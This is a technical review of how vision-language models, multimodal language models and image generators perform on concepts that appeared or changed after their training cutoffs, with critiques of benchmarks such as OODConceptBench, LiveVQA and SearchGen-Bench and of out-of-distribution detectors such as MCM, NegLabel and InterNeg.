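In the founding study, Garg and colleagues compared OpenAI's publicly available CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, with models from the public OpenCLIP collection, many of them trained on web data up to 2022. They measured how each model's retrieval score changed between image–text pairs from 2014–2016 and pairs from 2021–2022. OpenAI's models lost about 8% on the later pairs relative to the OpenCLIP models.

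Standard tests did not reveal this. They usually compare a model's accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on altered versions, such as sketches of the same classes. OpenAI's models looked slightly more robust than the newer ones on that comparison.

The pattern stayed the same when Garg and colleagues retrained OpenCLIP models without the test pairs. They ran this check because the original models' training data came from the same web archive as the test and might have included some of the test pairs, giving those models an unfair advantage.

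The gap was notably wider on pairs whose captions mention COVID and almost disappeared on pairs from Flickr. In the classification task, it was only about 1% overall. For motor vehicles, the main text reports 4%, but the appendix reports about 7% without explaining the difference.

The 8% is not a failure rate on new concepts, because most pictures from 2021–2022 show things that already existed in 2020, and the pictures themselves had also changed. Garg and colleagues noticed better image quality and fewer objects centred on a white background. The gap is wider on the COVID pairs, which come closest to a test of new concepts, as one would expect if new concepts cause much of the loss. Classification can't fully measure this effect, because a fixed class list has no class for a new thing.

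OpenAI's models also differ from the OpenCLIP models in more than their dates. Garg and colleagues partly solved this problem by training their own models the same way on data through each successive year. The models they retrained from scratch each time on web data scored on average 13.3 points lower on later years than on their last training year. The loss was 3.4 points on the Reddit data and 24.0 points on the Flickr data.

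The large loss on Flickr is surprising, since OpenAI's models showed no special weakness there. But the models with the large loss were trained on much less data, all of it from Flickr. Test photos from a given period may also have often come from the same users and events as that period's training photos, which would raise scores when the training and test periods match. A loss measured on one source therefore doesn't transfer to another, so an operator should take test images from the kind of source the system will be used on.

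Some of the models that Garg and colleagues trained had similar scores on standard tests but differed by more than 6% on retrieval with data from 2021–2022. An operator who chooses a model by its ImageNet accuracy could therefore pick one that does worse on recent pictures.

### Which classes change fastest

In *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of classes than motor vehicles. They collected 951,176 Flickr photos of 107 classes, such as cars, laptops, skyscrapers and lions, and divided them into five two-year periods from 2007–2008 to 2019–2020. They trained a linear classifier on a frozen image encoder's embeddings of photos from one period, then tested it on photos from the others.

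Accuracy usually fell as the training and test periods moved further apart, whether the test photos were older or newer than the training photos. With 200 training photos per class, the largest loss was 5.5% for a CLIP encoder and 7.2% for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. A similar encoder trained only on the standard ImageNet classes lost up to 9.0%.

Human-made things changed more than natural ones. Cars and laptops get new designs every few years, while a lion looks the same in 2020 as in 2007. But people uploaded photos of vintage cars in both periods, so old designs do not disappear from the data when new ones arrive. The set contains only two classes of electronic device, and Pégeot and colleagues left electronics out of their comparison, although phones and similar products are among the things an operator would most want to know about.

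They also found a way to estimate the change before training a new classifier. They measured how far a class's embeddings moved between two periods using the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of two sets of vectors. Topics with larger distances generally lost more accuracy. An operator could use this distance to decide which classes need new photos first, but calculating it requires correctly labelled photos from both periods.

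A frozen model would probably lose more than these results show. CLIP's training data run up to 2020, so the encoder had most likely learned from pictures from every period in the test, and only the small classifier on top was out of date. The study also didn't test new concepts, because each class needed at least 100 training photos and 40 test photos in every year, which ruled out a product launched in 2015, for example.

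Holzinger and Colletti tested how well models could tell male from female students in American school portraits from 1905 to 2013. Convolutional networks trained only on the portraits reached up to about 93% accuracy on their own period but lost up to 13.9 points on later ones. Frozen encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, with a newly trained linear classifier, started lower and lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points. These smaller losses may not mean that the encoders handle change better, because their pretraining on modern web images probably included the later hairstyles. The results are more useful as a warning that the most accurate model on current data may lose the most accuracy later.

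### OODConceptBench and its threshold

OODConceptBench (October 2026), the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, uses 560 concept phrases instead of a fixed class list. The phrases are divided equally among seven categories. One category, "time-lagged", covers concepts affected by the passage of time. The others cover synthetic or fictional things, cultural blindspots, fine-grained textures, unusual environments, unusual viewpoints, and pictures containing text that conflicts with what they show. The images come from web searches and image generators.

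Luo and colleagues used one model, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, to filter the images. They removed those that resembled common ImageNet classes or a set of rarer reference classes, which left a full set of 30,752 images. From these, they selected a hard subset of the 14,285 images that were least similar to their own concept phrases.

An image counts as recognised if its similarity to its own concept exceeds a threshold, which Luo and colleagues set separately for each of the 37 models:

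1. Take 2,000 ordinary images, with 500 each from four standard datasets (handwritten digits, pets and two sets of everyday objects).
2. For each image, record its highest similarity to any of the 553 concept phrases that have images in the full set.
3. Sort the 2,000 scores from lowest to highest and use the 1,901st as the threshold.

Using 1,901 keeps the chance of a false match just under 5% for ordinary images from the same mix. A new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the new ranking, and 100 of those places are above the threshold.

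Each model needs its own threshold because models use different scales. The threshold is about 0.295 for one of OpenAI's CLIP models and about 0.10 for the SigLIP models. The 5% guarantee holds only for images like the 2,000 in the sample, and those tiny object photos and handwritten digits are not much like what users upload.

The threshold also misses the error that matters most for many new products, which is mistaking them for older ones. Suppose a photo of a new phone has similarity 0.31 to its own name and 0.33 to the name of last year's model. With a threshold of 0.295, the benchmark counts the phone as recognised. But in zero-shot classification between the two names, CLIP would give last year's model a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

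### Recognition by release year

Average recognition rose between 2021 and 2025, but not steadily:

| Release year | Models | Full set, % | Hard subset, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9 | 41.1 |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6 | 51.4 |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5 | 52.4 |

Luo and colleagues correctly conclude that later models are not necessarily better at recognising such concepts, but the dip in 2023 comes mostly from which models they included. Two of the 16 models from that year came from small training runs and recognised 1.3% and 25.1% of the full set. Without them, the 2023 averages would be 70.0% on the full set and 46.2% on the hard subset.

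The models from each year also come from a different family. The 2021 models are all versions of OpenAI's CLIP, the 2024 models all belong to the DFN family, and the 2025 models are all versions of SigLIP2.

Recognition of time-lagged concepts on the full set rose from 30% to 54% between 2021 and 2025, the largest rise of any category. On the hard subset, it rose from 12.7% to 43.8%.

### How far the benchmark's design explains its results

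The hard subset is unfair to the 2021 models. Luo and colleagues included an image only if CLIP ViT-B/32 gave it a similarity below 0.3031 to its own concept. That model's recognition threshold is 0.2949, so it could recognise an image in the subset only if the similarity fell between these two numbers. Its score dropped from 60.5% on the full set to 15.0% on the hard subset, largely because of this selection.

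Three of the five models from 2021 are versions of ViT-B/32. They averaged 13.6% on the hard subset, while the other two, which use the ViT-B/16 encoder, averaged 36.6%. The SigLIP2 models also use a B/16 encoder, so 36.6% is the fairer starting point. The rise from 36.6% to 52.4% in 2025 is about half the rise in the published averages.

Recognition of time-lagged concepts still improved a great deal on this fairer comparison. The two B/16 models from 2021 recognised 18.4% and 22.0% of the time-lagged images in the hard subset, while the 2025 models averaged 43.8%. But most of the improvement seems to have come early. One ConvNeXt model from 2022 reached 44.8%, and a MetaCLIP model from 2023 reached 46.7%, slightly above the best of the 2025 models.

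SigLIP2 also did not improve much more over SigLIP on time-lagged concepts than on all concepts. Recognition of time-lagged concepts rose by 8.7 points on the hard subset, and recognition of all concepts rose by 7.5. If fresher data were the main cause, we would expect a bigger difference between these gains.

Another problem is that a web search for a recent name often returns pictures of something else. Luo and colleagues removed broken files by hand but did not correct the labels, reasoning that later filters would deal with ordinary search errors. The last filter instead tends to put these errors in the hard subset, because a picture of the wrong thing has a low similarity to its label. Web images make up 48% of the full set and 62% of the hard subset.

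This weakens the paper's first finding, that all 37 models do worse on the hard subset than on the full set. One explanation is that concepts that are difficult for one CLIP model are difficult for the others too. But mislabelled images would produce the same pattern, because a good model should also reject a wrong label. The time-lagged category may be the most affected. About 77% of its images in the full set went into the hard subset, compared with about half or less in every other category. These images could be hard because the concepts were new to CLIP, or because the search engine returned the wrong pictures. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require checking the labels by hand.

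Generated images cause the opposite problem, because an image drawn to fit a phrase may match it better than a real photo does. In the full set, the average similarity to the assigned concept was 0.036 higher for generated images than for web images, a large difference when the threshold is around 0.3. The time-lagged images all come from one kind of source, so this comparison can't show whether the source affects their scores.

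The hard subset also depends heavily on the exact filter settings. When Luo and colleagues moved the cut-off of the first filter by up to 5% in either direction, the subset shrank to as few as 4,967 images or grew to as many as 16,786.

The full set is therefore better evidence, because it was not filtered by similarity to the assigned concept. In that set, time-lagged concepts were the hardest category in both 2021 and 2025, although the gap to the next-hardest category shrank from 26 points to about 5. It is reasonable to conclude that OpenAI's 2021 models are a poor choice for recent concepts and that several later models are better. The exact recognition rates are much less certain, and release year alone is not a good way to choose among models from 2022 onward.

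Luo and colleagues compare models by release year but don't compare each concept's date with each model's training cutoff, so the time-lagged scores can't separate things that appeared after training from things that only changed. All 37 models are also contrastive. A multimodal language model can decline to answer or describe an object it can't name, and a similarity threshold doesn't measure either behavior.

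## Testing answers and generated images on events after the cutoff

A multimodal language model produces text, so a tester can ask it what a recent news photo shows and record whether it answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. Image generators are harder to test because someone has to judge whether a picture of a new thing looks right.

### Recent scores on LiveVQA

The main test of this kind for language models is LiveVQA, a set of questions about pictures published between April 2024 and early May 2025. *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. Current models do fairly well on it. In October 2026, *Neos* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 300 of the questions without search tools. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 73.0% correctly, Kimi K3 72.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.3%. Even Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, reached 54.7%.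 In March 2026, *MM-DeepResearch* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had reported 44.4% for GPT-5 and 28.1% for GPT-4o. The models in Fu and colleagues' paper had mostly scored below 30% on the easier questions in 2025.

The three papers don't all use the same selection of questions, so these numbers can't show exactly how much models improved. The numbers also don't show that current models can name things they have never seen. Everything in LiveVQA predates GPT-5.6 Sol's official cutoff in early 2026, so the model's training data probably include reports of the same events, and perhaps the published questions and answers.

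Fresh questions give a very different result. The 15 models tested on the multilingual successor benchmark, *Worldwide LiveVQA* (2026), scored close to random without search. A fixed set of questions about new concepts apparently stays useful for only about one generation of models. The 2025 results are still the more detailed evidence on how models behave after their cutoff, but they describe models that are now old.

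### How the questions work

Fu and colleagues took pictures from news sites such as the BBC and CNN, short English-language YouTube videos, and academic papers. GPT-4.1 discarded pictures that didn't show the event (a close-up of a pen, for example) and wrote questions from the accompanying text. Four of the researchers checked samples of its work, and more than 97% passed.

A first-level question asks for the name of a place, person, organisation, event or object in the picture. A second-level question asks for something the picture alone can't show, such as a reason, a date or a number. For a photo of a flooded town, a first-level question might ask which town it is, and a second-level question might ask how many people had to leave. The test set has 1,500 questions at each level.

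Here are the percentages of correct answers without search, with each model's stated cutoff:

| Model | Cutoff | First level: news / video / papers | Second level: news / video / papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | 27.0 / 22.0 / 0.4 | 5.2 / 7.2 / 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 28.0 / 17.4 / 0.6 | 4.4 / 2.4 / 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 26.2 / 16.4 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 4.4 / 4.4 |
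| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 | 20.2 / 19.0 / 0.6 | 5.8 / 6.0 / 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | 21.0 / 16.4 / 1.0 | 3.8 / 4.6 / 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Unknown | 12.4 / 9.4 / 0.0 | 1.4 / 3.6 / 3.6 |

The scores for each source are safer to use than the paper's averages, some of which don't match the scores in their rows. For example, GPT-4.1's three second-level scores average 4.2%, but the printed average is 3.0%.

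The near-zero scores on papers are weak evidence that models fail because the papers appeared after the cutoff. The first-level questions about papers show one figure and ask for the paper's title or first author, which hardly anyone could name for a paper of any age.

The news questions are more informative, especially when grouped by the type of answer. GPT-4.1 named 51% of organisations, 39% of locations and 36% of objects, but only 15% of events. Many of the organisations and locations existed long before the cutoff, so a model can name them in a 2025 photo without knowing anything new. Events are the closest of the four types to new concepts, and no model without search got more than 19% of them right.

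GPT-4.1 named only 6% of people and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10%, compared with 46% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained models to avoid naming real people from their faces, so the gap probably doesn't reflect a difference in knowledge. Even with image search, OpenAI's o3 named only 5% of people, compared with 47% of locations.

### What models did when they did not know

A wrong answer usually does more harm than "I don't know". Fu and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort each response into correct, not attempted or incorrect:

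| Model | Correct, % | Declined, % | Wrong, % | Correct among answers given, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.2 | 64.2 | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.2 | 58.4 | 25.4 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 52.4 | 31.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.6 | 55.8 | 31.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 6.9 | 36.2 | 56.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.4 | 24.0 | 63.6 | 16.3 |

The shares of correct answers are close to the models' average first-level scores, so the table seems to describe first-level questions only.

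Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemma 3 27B differed by less than 2 points in accuracy, but Gemma gave about three times as many wrong answers. An operator who compared only accuracy would miss this. Even the most cautious model was wrong on about 60% of the questions it answered.

The share of questions a model declines is an imperfect measure of how often it detects that it lacks the information to answer. GPT-4.1 probably declined some questions because they required identifying a person by their face, and it might have refused to name even a politician who appeared thousands of times in its training data.

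Fu and colleagues also asked each model to state how confident it was. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. All the models tested were overconfident, with accuracy well below their stated confidence. GPT-4.1 was better calibrated than its smaller versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at low confidence and Gemini 2.5 Pro at high confidence.

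Part of this overconfidence may come from how Fu and colleagues chose the questions. They removed those that several strong models could answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, each with 80% confidence, and gets 80 right. If the filter removes 60 of those 80 questions because other models could answer them too, the model is right on only 20 of the remaining 40. It then looks overconfident, with 50% accuracy at 80% confidence.

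### How much of the failure is due to the cutoff?

The same filter makes the low accuracy hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues tried the questions on four of the models in the tables above (the largest Qwen2.5-VL, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and removed any question that two or more could answer. At most one of the four could answer each remaining question, so their scores can't add up to more than 100%. On first-level news questions, they add up to 93.6%.

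These models therefore scored almost as high as the filter allowed, since it limited their average to about 25% however easy the original questions were. The limit is approximate because a model may answer differently when asked again, but it still makes GPT-4.1's 27% a poor estimate of how often the model can identify what is in a recent news photo. The filter matters less for videos, where the four scores add up to 65.2%.

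Pęzik and colleagues used a better filter for the text-only news questions in *LLMLagBench*. They reviewed 8,400 candidate questions by hand and rejected those that someone could have answered before the event, such as questions about regularly scheduled events. Because they did not use model scores to choose questions, their filter did not lower scores in the same way.

Most of LiveVQA's news and videos probably date from early 2025, after all the stated cutoffs, even though its period begins before GPT-4.1's cutoff and nine months before Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Fu and colleagues found it very difficult to collect news and videos more than two months old.

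A bigger problem is that some questions don't require recent knowledge. *QuizRank* (2025) gives October 2023 as the end of the training data for GPT-4o's November 2024 version. If Yao and colleagues used a version with that cutoff, it correctly answered 28.1% of their LiveVQA questions without having seen any data from the period they cover. It could have recognised an old building in a new photo, or guessed.

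Faulty questions probably explain few of the failures. With search tools, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 94.0% of He and colleagues' 300 questions correctly.

### Comparing questions from before and after a cutoff

To find out how much the cutoff itself matters, a tester needs similar questions from both sides of it. The pictures should come from the same sources and show the same kinds of thing, and the tester should write and filter all the questions in the same way. As in the dated image tests, a newer model trained on both periods shows how much harder the later questions are. The effect of the cutoff is then

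$$\text{effect} = (B_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{old}}) - (B_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}})$$

where *B* is a model's accuracy on questions from before the older model's cutoff and *A* its accuracy on questions from after it.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a text-only test on human-written puzzles, shows why the newer model is needed. All nine models scored 6 to 24 points lower on recent puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. But three of the nine had stated cutoffs as late as June 2026, so the recent puzzles were not new relative to their training. Two of those three, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5, still had drops of 24 and 16 points, among the largest in the test. The recent set also had only 56 puzzles, so each drop has a standard error of about 8 points. For a model with accuracy near 50%, a tester would need about 400 questions from each period to detect a 10-point drop four times out of five.

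Newer models also tend to be better in general. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared how well 36 language models recognised people's names. Models with later cutoffs recognised more names from the author lists of two recent AI reports, but they also recognised more people who were well known before any of the cutoffs, such as Geoffrey Hinton. After the researchers subtracted the improvement for comparable long-known names, models were no better at recognising either report's authors when the report came out before their cutoff. Most of these authors had probably appeared in too few documents for a model to learn their names.

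The tester should also leave out the months just before the cutoff. *KoAGE* (2026) tested language models on new Korean words and found that accuracy on words from before the cutoff rose by 3.5 points for each year the word had been in use, after accounting for how often people had mentioned it. A word coined two months before the cutoff is therefore almost as hard as one coined afterward. Accuracy also rose by 5.5 points for each step on a logarithmic scale of mentions, so a tester who compares famous old things with obscure new ones will overstate the effect of time.

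The form of the question can also affect whether accuracy falls after the cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of question made from the same mathematics and physics papers. For the first kind, a language model turned theorems into multi-step problems. Accuracy on these was 2.2 points higher after the cutoff, on average across eight models. For the second kind, the researchers blanked out words in the papers' abstracts. Accuracy on these mostly fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points for the three models tested on these papers and by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three other models tested on an earlier set.

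A model can solve a problem about a theorem by reasoning, even if it hasn't read the paper, but it can't deduce the name of a new product. Questions that rely on reasoning would therefore probably hide the effect of the cutoff. A language model wrote LiveVQA's first-level questions, but they are closer to the blanked-out words because they rely less on reasoning.

*QuizRank* reports the closest matched test with images, a small one covering eight concepts. Each concept had one photo uploaded before August 2019 and another uploaded after August 2024, and GPT-4o was asked the same questions about both. The two photos scored equally for four concepts. The newer photo scored one question higher for three concepts, and the older photo scored one question higher for one.

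This suggests that GPT-4o has little trouble with new photos of old things, but eight pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect. The pairs also don't compare old things with new ones, which is the more important comparison. An operator could do that with, for example, photos of several phone models launched well before the cutoff and several launched after it.

### Testing image generators

SearchGen-Bench, which Wang and colleagues released in July 2026, tests image generators' knowledge. They started from 20,840 prompts that people typed into a commercial image service (10,840 according to the appendix) and sorted the failures into twelve kinds. Two of these concern time: recent things, such as the mascot of a new event, and current facts, such as league standings. The other ten include game characters, national symbols, historical armour, regional crafts, app screens and charts.

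Wang and colleagues made the test prompts by putting entities from users' real requests into templates, and a language model rewrote the results to sound natural. The test has 651 prompts that require outside knowledge and 100 that generators handle well without it.

An automatic judge gives each picture up to nine scores. Four depend on knowledge and measure how well the picture matches a checklist of visible details, a scoring guide written for the prompt, the request itself, and reference photos. The other five measure how well the picture is made, including its sharpness, composition and physical plausibility. For a prompt for a Chinese celebrity working in a field in the 1970s, the checklist covers whether the face is recognisable, the clothes suit the period and the hoe has the right shape.

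The four open generators scored between 21.5 and 27.9 out of 100 on the prompts that require outside knowledge. Each cell below gives the score on the 100 familiar prompts, then the score on the other 651:

| Generator | Overall | Checklist | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 49.3 / 21.5 | 52.3 / 18.2 | 58.0 / 30.5 |
| Flux.2 Klein 4B | 51.0 / 24.1 | 54.7 / 19.8 | 61.3 / 37.2 |
| Flux.2 Klein 9B | 57.8 / 26.7 | 63.8 / 24.2 | 63.8 / 36.8 |
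| Qwen-Image | 67.4 / 27.9 | 74.8 / 24.8 | 68.3 / 40.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro (commercial) | 75.0 / 65.3 | 82.8 / 64.4 | 71.5 / 71.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 (commercial) | 71.1 / 71.0 | 78.6 / 71.2 | 69.0 / 75.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the open generators lack knowledge rather than drawing skill. The scores only partly support this. Qwen-Image's checklist score fell by 50 points, but its image quality score also fell by 28, and its score for text inside pictures fell from 63.0 to 8.7. Some prompts are for timelines, app screens or labelled diagrams, which are hard to draw even with all the facts. The judge may also mark down the whole picture when the subject is wrong.

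The choice of familiar prompts also exaggerates the gap, because Wang and colleagues picked prompts that generators already handled well. They appear to have relied mainly on Qwen-Image to decide which prompts were familiar, and Qwen-Image has the largest drop of the four open generators.

Search may account for part of the commercial systems' high scores. The main text attributes GPT-Image-2's result to live search, but the appendix notes that public documentation doesn't specify whether these services search before generating an image. The scores therefore apply to the whole product, which may include more than a frozen generator.

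The benchmark's results also don't show how often generators fail on new concepts, because the paper gives one score for all twelve kinds of failure. Its main example of a recent subject is the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo, which the organisers unveiled in 2022, years before the release of these generators. The mascot is therefore more likely to be rare in their training data than missing because of a cutoff. An operator who cares about new products should write a separate set of prompts and check each product's launch date.

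### When the judge has a cutoff too

The automatic judge in SearchGen-Bench is Gemini 3 Flash, a multimodal language model with its own training cutoff. If a phone came out after that cutoff, the judge's training data doesn't show what it looks like. The judge may accept a picture of an invented phone because it looks plausible, or reject an accurate picture because the phone doesn't look like last year's model.

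These errors can badly distort a result. If a generator is right in a share *p* of cases, and the judge accepts a share *s* of correct pictures and a share *f* of wrong ones, the measured score is

$$m = p\,s + (1 - p)\,f$$

Suppose 20% of the generator's pictures are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct pictures and 60% of wrong ones. The measured score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 66%.

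Grading text answers is easier. In LiveVQA, Gemini 2.0 Flash only had to compare each response with a reference answer taken from the source. Zhang and colleagues list its cutoff as August 2024, before most of the news photos, but it did not need to recognise anything in them. It might still fail to recognise that two names mean the same company if the company changed its name after the cutoff.

A judge scoring generated images needs reference photos and a checklist. Wang and colleagues give their judge both, along with a short note on what each photo shows, and instruct it to use the photos only for comparison. If a prompt has no reference photos, the judge does not score likeness. On 500 images, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human ratings, though the agreement was weaker for images with a lot of text.

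The human raters used the same checklists, so this agreement can't show that the checklists are correct. A language model chose the details each prompt would test, and it could also be out of date. The main safeguard is that human annotators checked whether the prompt and saved search results were enough to answer each item.

Someone testing a model on a new product should therefore base the checklist on the maker's photos or dated news pictures, and ask about visible details. "Are there three cameras in a vertical row?" is a better question than "Does this look like the new phone?" because a judge can answer it without knowing the phone. The date of each reference photo matters because early leaks and prototypes often differ from the final product.

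The tester can also measure the judge's errors directly. A person who knows the product labels a sample of generated pictures as right or wrong, and the judge then scores the same pictures. This gives estimates of *s* and *f*, and the true share of correct pictures is approximately

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

In the example above, this is (0.66 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60), or 20%. If *s* and *f* are nearly equal, the judge can't distinguish the new product from a wrong one, so people will have to grade the pictures.

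## Detecting an unfamiliar concept while the system runs

A running system receives unlabeled photos, so it can't measure its accuracy the way a dated test does. A detector estimates whether the model's answer for each photo is safe to use. Most detectors for contrastive models calculate a score that tends to be higher for familiar concepts, and reject any photo that scores below a threshold. The system can then abstain by declining to answer or passing the photo to a person or another tool.

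### Maximum concept matching

Most later methods build on maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. MCM needs only a model such as CLIP and the names of the known classes.

MCM applies the zero-shot classification rule to these names and uses the largest probability as the photo's score:

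$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where *s_i* is the photo's cosine similarity to the *i*-th name. The detector accepts the photo if its score reaches a threshold, usually one that 95% of known photos pass.

Ming and colleagues use *T* = 1, where CLIP normally uses 0.01. With *K* labels, the score is then roughly

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\exp(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

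where *s̄* is the average similarity over all the labels. The score therefore measures how far the best label stands above the average one, while CLIP's usual percentage depends mostly on the closest rivals. With 100 labels and an average similarity of 0.16, a photo whose best similarity is 0.26 scores 0.0111, and one whose best is 0.22 scores 0.0106. The gap looks tiny, but the detector only needs the scores to be in the right order.

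The comparison with the average helps because a photo of something unknown tends to be about equally similar to every label. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known list, MCM wrongly accepted 43% of unknown photos, compared with 69% when Ming and colleagues used the highest similarity alone.

The same method can look much better or worse with another list. With a list of car models, MCM accepted only 0.08% of unknown photos, but the unknown photos in the test showed plants, scenes and textures. The test contained no unfamiliar cars, which a car company would want to detect.

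### AUROC, FPR95 and the number of alarms

Papers on detection usually report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a random known photo scores higher than a random unknown one. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of unknown photos that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known photos, so lower is better. "Positive" here means "known", so a false positive is a missed new concept rather than a false alarm, which is a known photo that the detector rejects.

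Suppose a system receives 10,000 photos a day, 100 of them show new concepts, and the detector has an FPR95 of 65%.

| | Photos | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 9,900 | 9,405 | 495 |
| New | 100 | 65 | 35 |

The detector raises 530 alarms, and 35 of them (6.6%) are correct. A reviewer would have to look at about 15 flagged photos to find one that shows a new concept, and the detector would still miss 65 such photos a day.

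A better detector would not reduce the false alarms, because the threshold rejects 5% of known photos by design. Even a detector that caught all 100 new photos would raise 595 alarms, and only 17% would be right. An operator could cut the false alarms to about 50 a day by choosing a threshold that rejects only 0.5% of known photos, but the detector would then miss more new photos, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many. It makes more sense to set the threshold by how many alarms the reviewers can handle, then measure how many new photos the detector catches at that threshold.

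### Negative labels

MCM compares a photo only with names on the list. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) add thousands of names that known photos should not match. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large database of English words, and encodes each one. It measures the distance from each word to every known label and takes the fifth percentile of those distances, which is close to the smallest one but less sensitive to a single odd label. It then keeps the 10,000 words with the largest values. The score is the share of the photo's total similarity that falls on known labels:

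$$S_{\text{Neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i} e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_i/T} + \sum_{j} e^{n_j/T}}$$

where *s_i* are the similarities to known labels and *n_j* those to negative labels.

The photo of the household robot, which CLIP labeled "vacuum cleaner" with 98% probability, had a similarity of 0.24 to that label and 0.20 to "suitcase". If one negative word has a similarity of 0.26, the score at *T* = 0.01 is only 12%, and the detector would probably reject the photo. A negative word can have this effect without naming the robot, as long as it matches the photo better than the known labels do.

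Thousands of weak matches can also lower a familiar object's score. Suppose a photo of a real vacuum cleaner has a similarity of 0.24 to its own label and 0.18 to each of 10,000 negative words. Each word has only 0.25% of the label's weight, but together they outweigh it 25 to 1, and the score falls to 4%. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting the words into groups, scoring each group separately and averaging the results. With 100 groups, the vacuum cleaner would score 80%.

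### InterNeg and learning from rejected photos

NegLabel chooses its words by comparing text with text, although CLIP's training compares images with text. A word can therefore be far from the label "triceratops" but close to photos of a triceratops. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method named InterNeg. It averages the embeddings of 16 photos from each known class and keeps a word only if it is farther from each class's average than that class's own name is. Of the remaining words, it selects the 2,000 that exceed those distances by the most in total.

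InterNeg also adds negative labels while it runs. When a photo scores below 0.35, it searches for an artificial word that makes the embedding of "a photo of [word]" match the photo's embedding. If the word passes the same distance test, it becomes a negative label.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods using CLIP's B/16 encoder and ImageNet's classes as the known list. The "distant" test sets show plants, scenes and textures, and the "near" sets are a harder benchmark whose classes are closer to those in ImageNet. AdaNeg is an earlier method that builds negative examples from the features of photos it has already judged.

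| Detector | Distant: AUROC / FPR95, % | Near: AUROC / FPR95, % |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.8 / 43.9 | 60.1 / 79.0 |
| NegLabel | 94.2 / 25.4 | 75.2 / 69.5 |
| AdaNeg | 96.7 / 18.9 | 76.7 / 67.5 |
| InterNeg | 97.4 / 14.0 | 82.2 / 65.4 |

The near results are the better guide for new products, which often resemble older ones. In the near results, InterNeg's FPR95 is almost exactly the 65% in the example above, only 4 points lower than NegLabel's.

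Nearly all of InterNeg's gain on the distant sets comes from learning while it runs. Choosing better words lowered FPR95 only from 25.4% to 24.1%, while keeping NegLabel's words and adding the artificial ones lowered it to 14.8%.

This could be useful after a product launch, because the first rejected photos of a new gadget would help the detector catch later ones. But it only works if those first photos score low. A new phone that looks like last year's model would probably score too high to trigger the process. Even if it scored low enough, the artificial word might be so close to ordinary phone photos that the distance test would discard it.

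Another concern is that new concepts are usually a small part of the stream. Xu and colleagues tested several mixtures of known and unknown photos, and InterNeg continued to outperform AdaNeg. The mixture closest to the example had 100 known photos for each unknown one, but it included only ten unknown photos, so each of them accounts for 10 points of FPR95.

*TINS* (2026) adopts InterNeg's way of choosing words. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that a class name's embedding is a poor substitute for photos of the class, and updates the class vectors using unlabelled photos from the stream.

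### Unknown things that resemble known ones

In September 2026, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues introduced a harder test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They collected mislabelled images from ImageNet itself, such as a Denison barb (a small striped fish) labelled as an electric ray. They started with 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Annotators checked each image using reverse image search and a language model's description, and kept only the 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes.

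No detector in the study had an FPR95 below 51%. The best score for CLIP's B/16 encoder among methods like MCM was 87%. Rozumnyi and colleagues also changed the negative labels while leaving the rest of NegLabel the same, and averaged the results over eight contrastive models:

| Negative labels | Mean FPR95, % |
|---|---|
| WordNet words far from the known labels | 74.6 |
| Similar things listed by a language model, 20 for each known class | 58.6 |
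| The correct names of the 655 images | 13.8 |

Negative labels chosen for being far from every known label rarely include the close relative that a photo shows. Asking a language model for close relatives takes little effort and improved the result for all eight models, so operators who use negative labels should probably do it.

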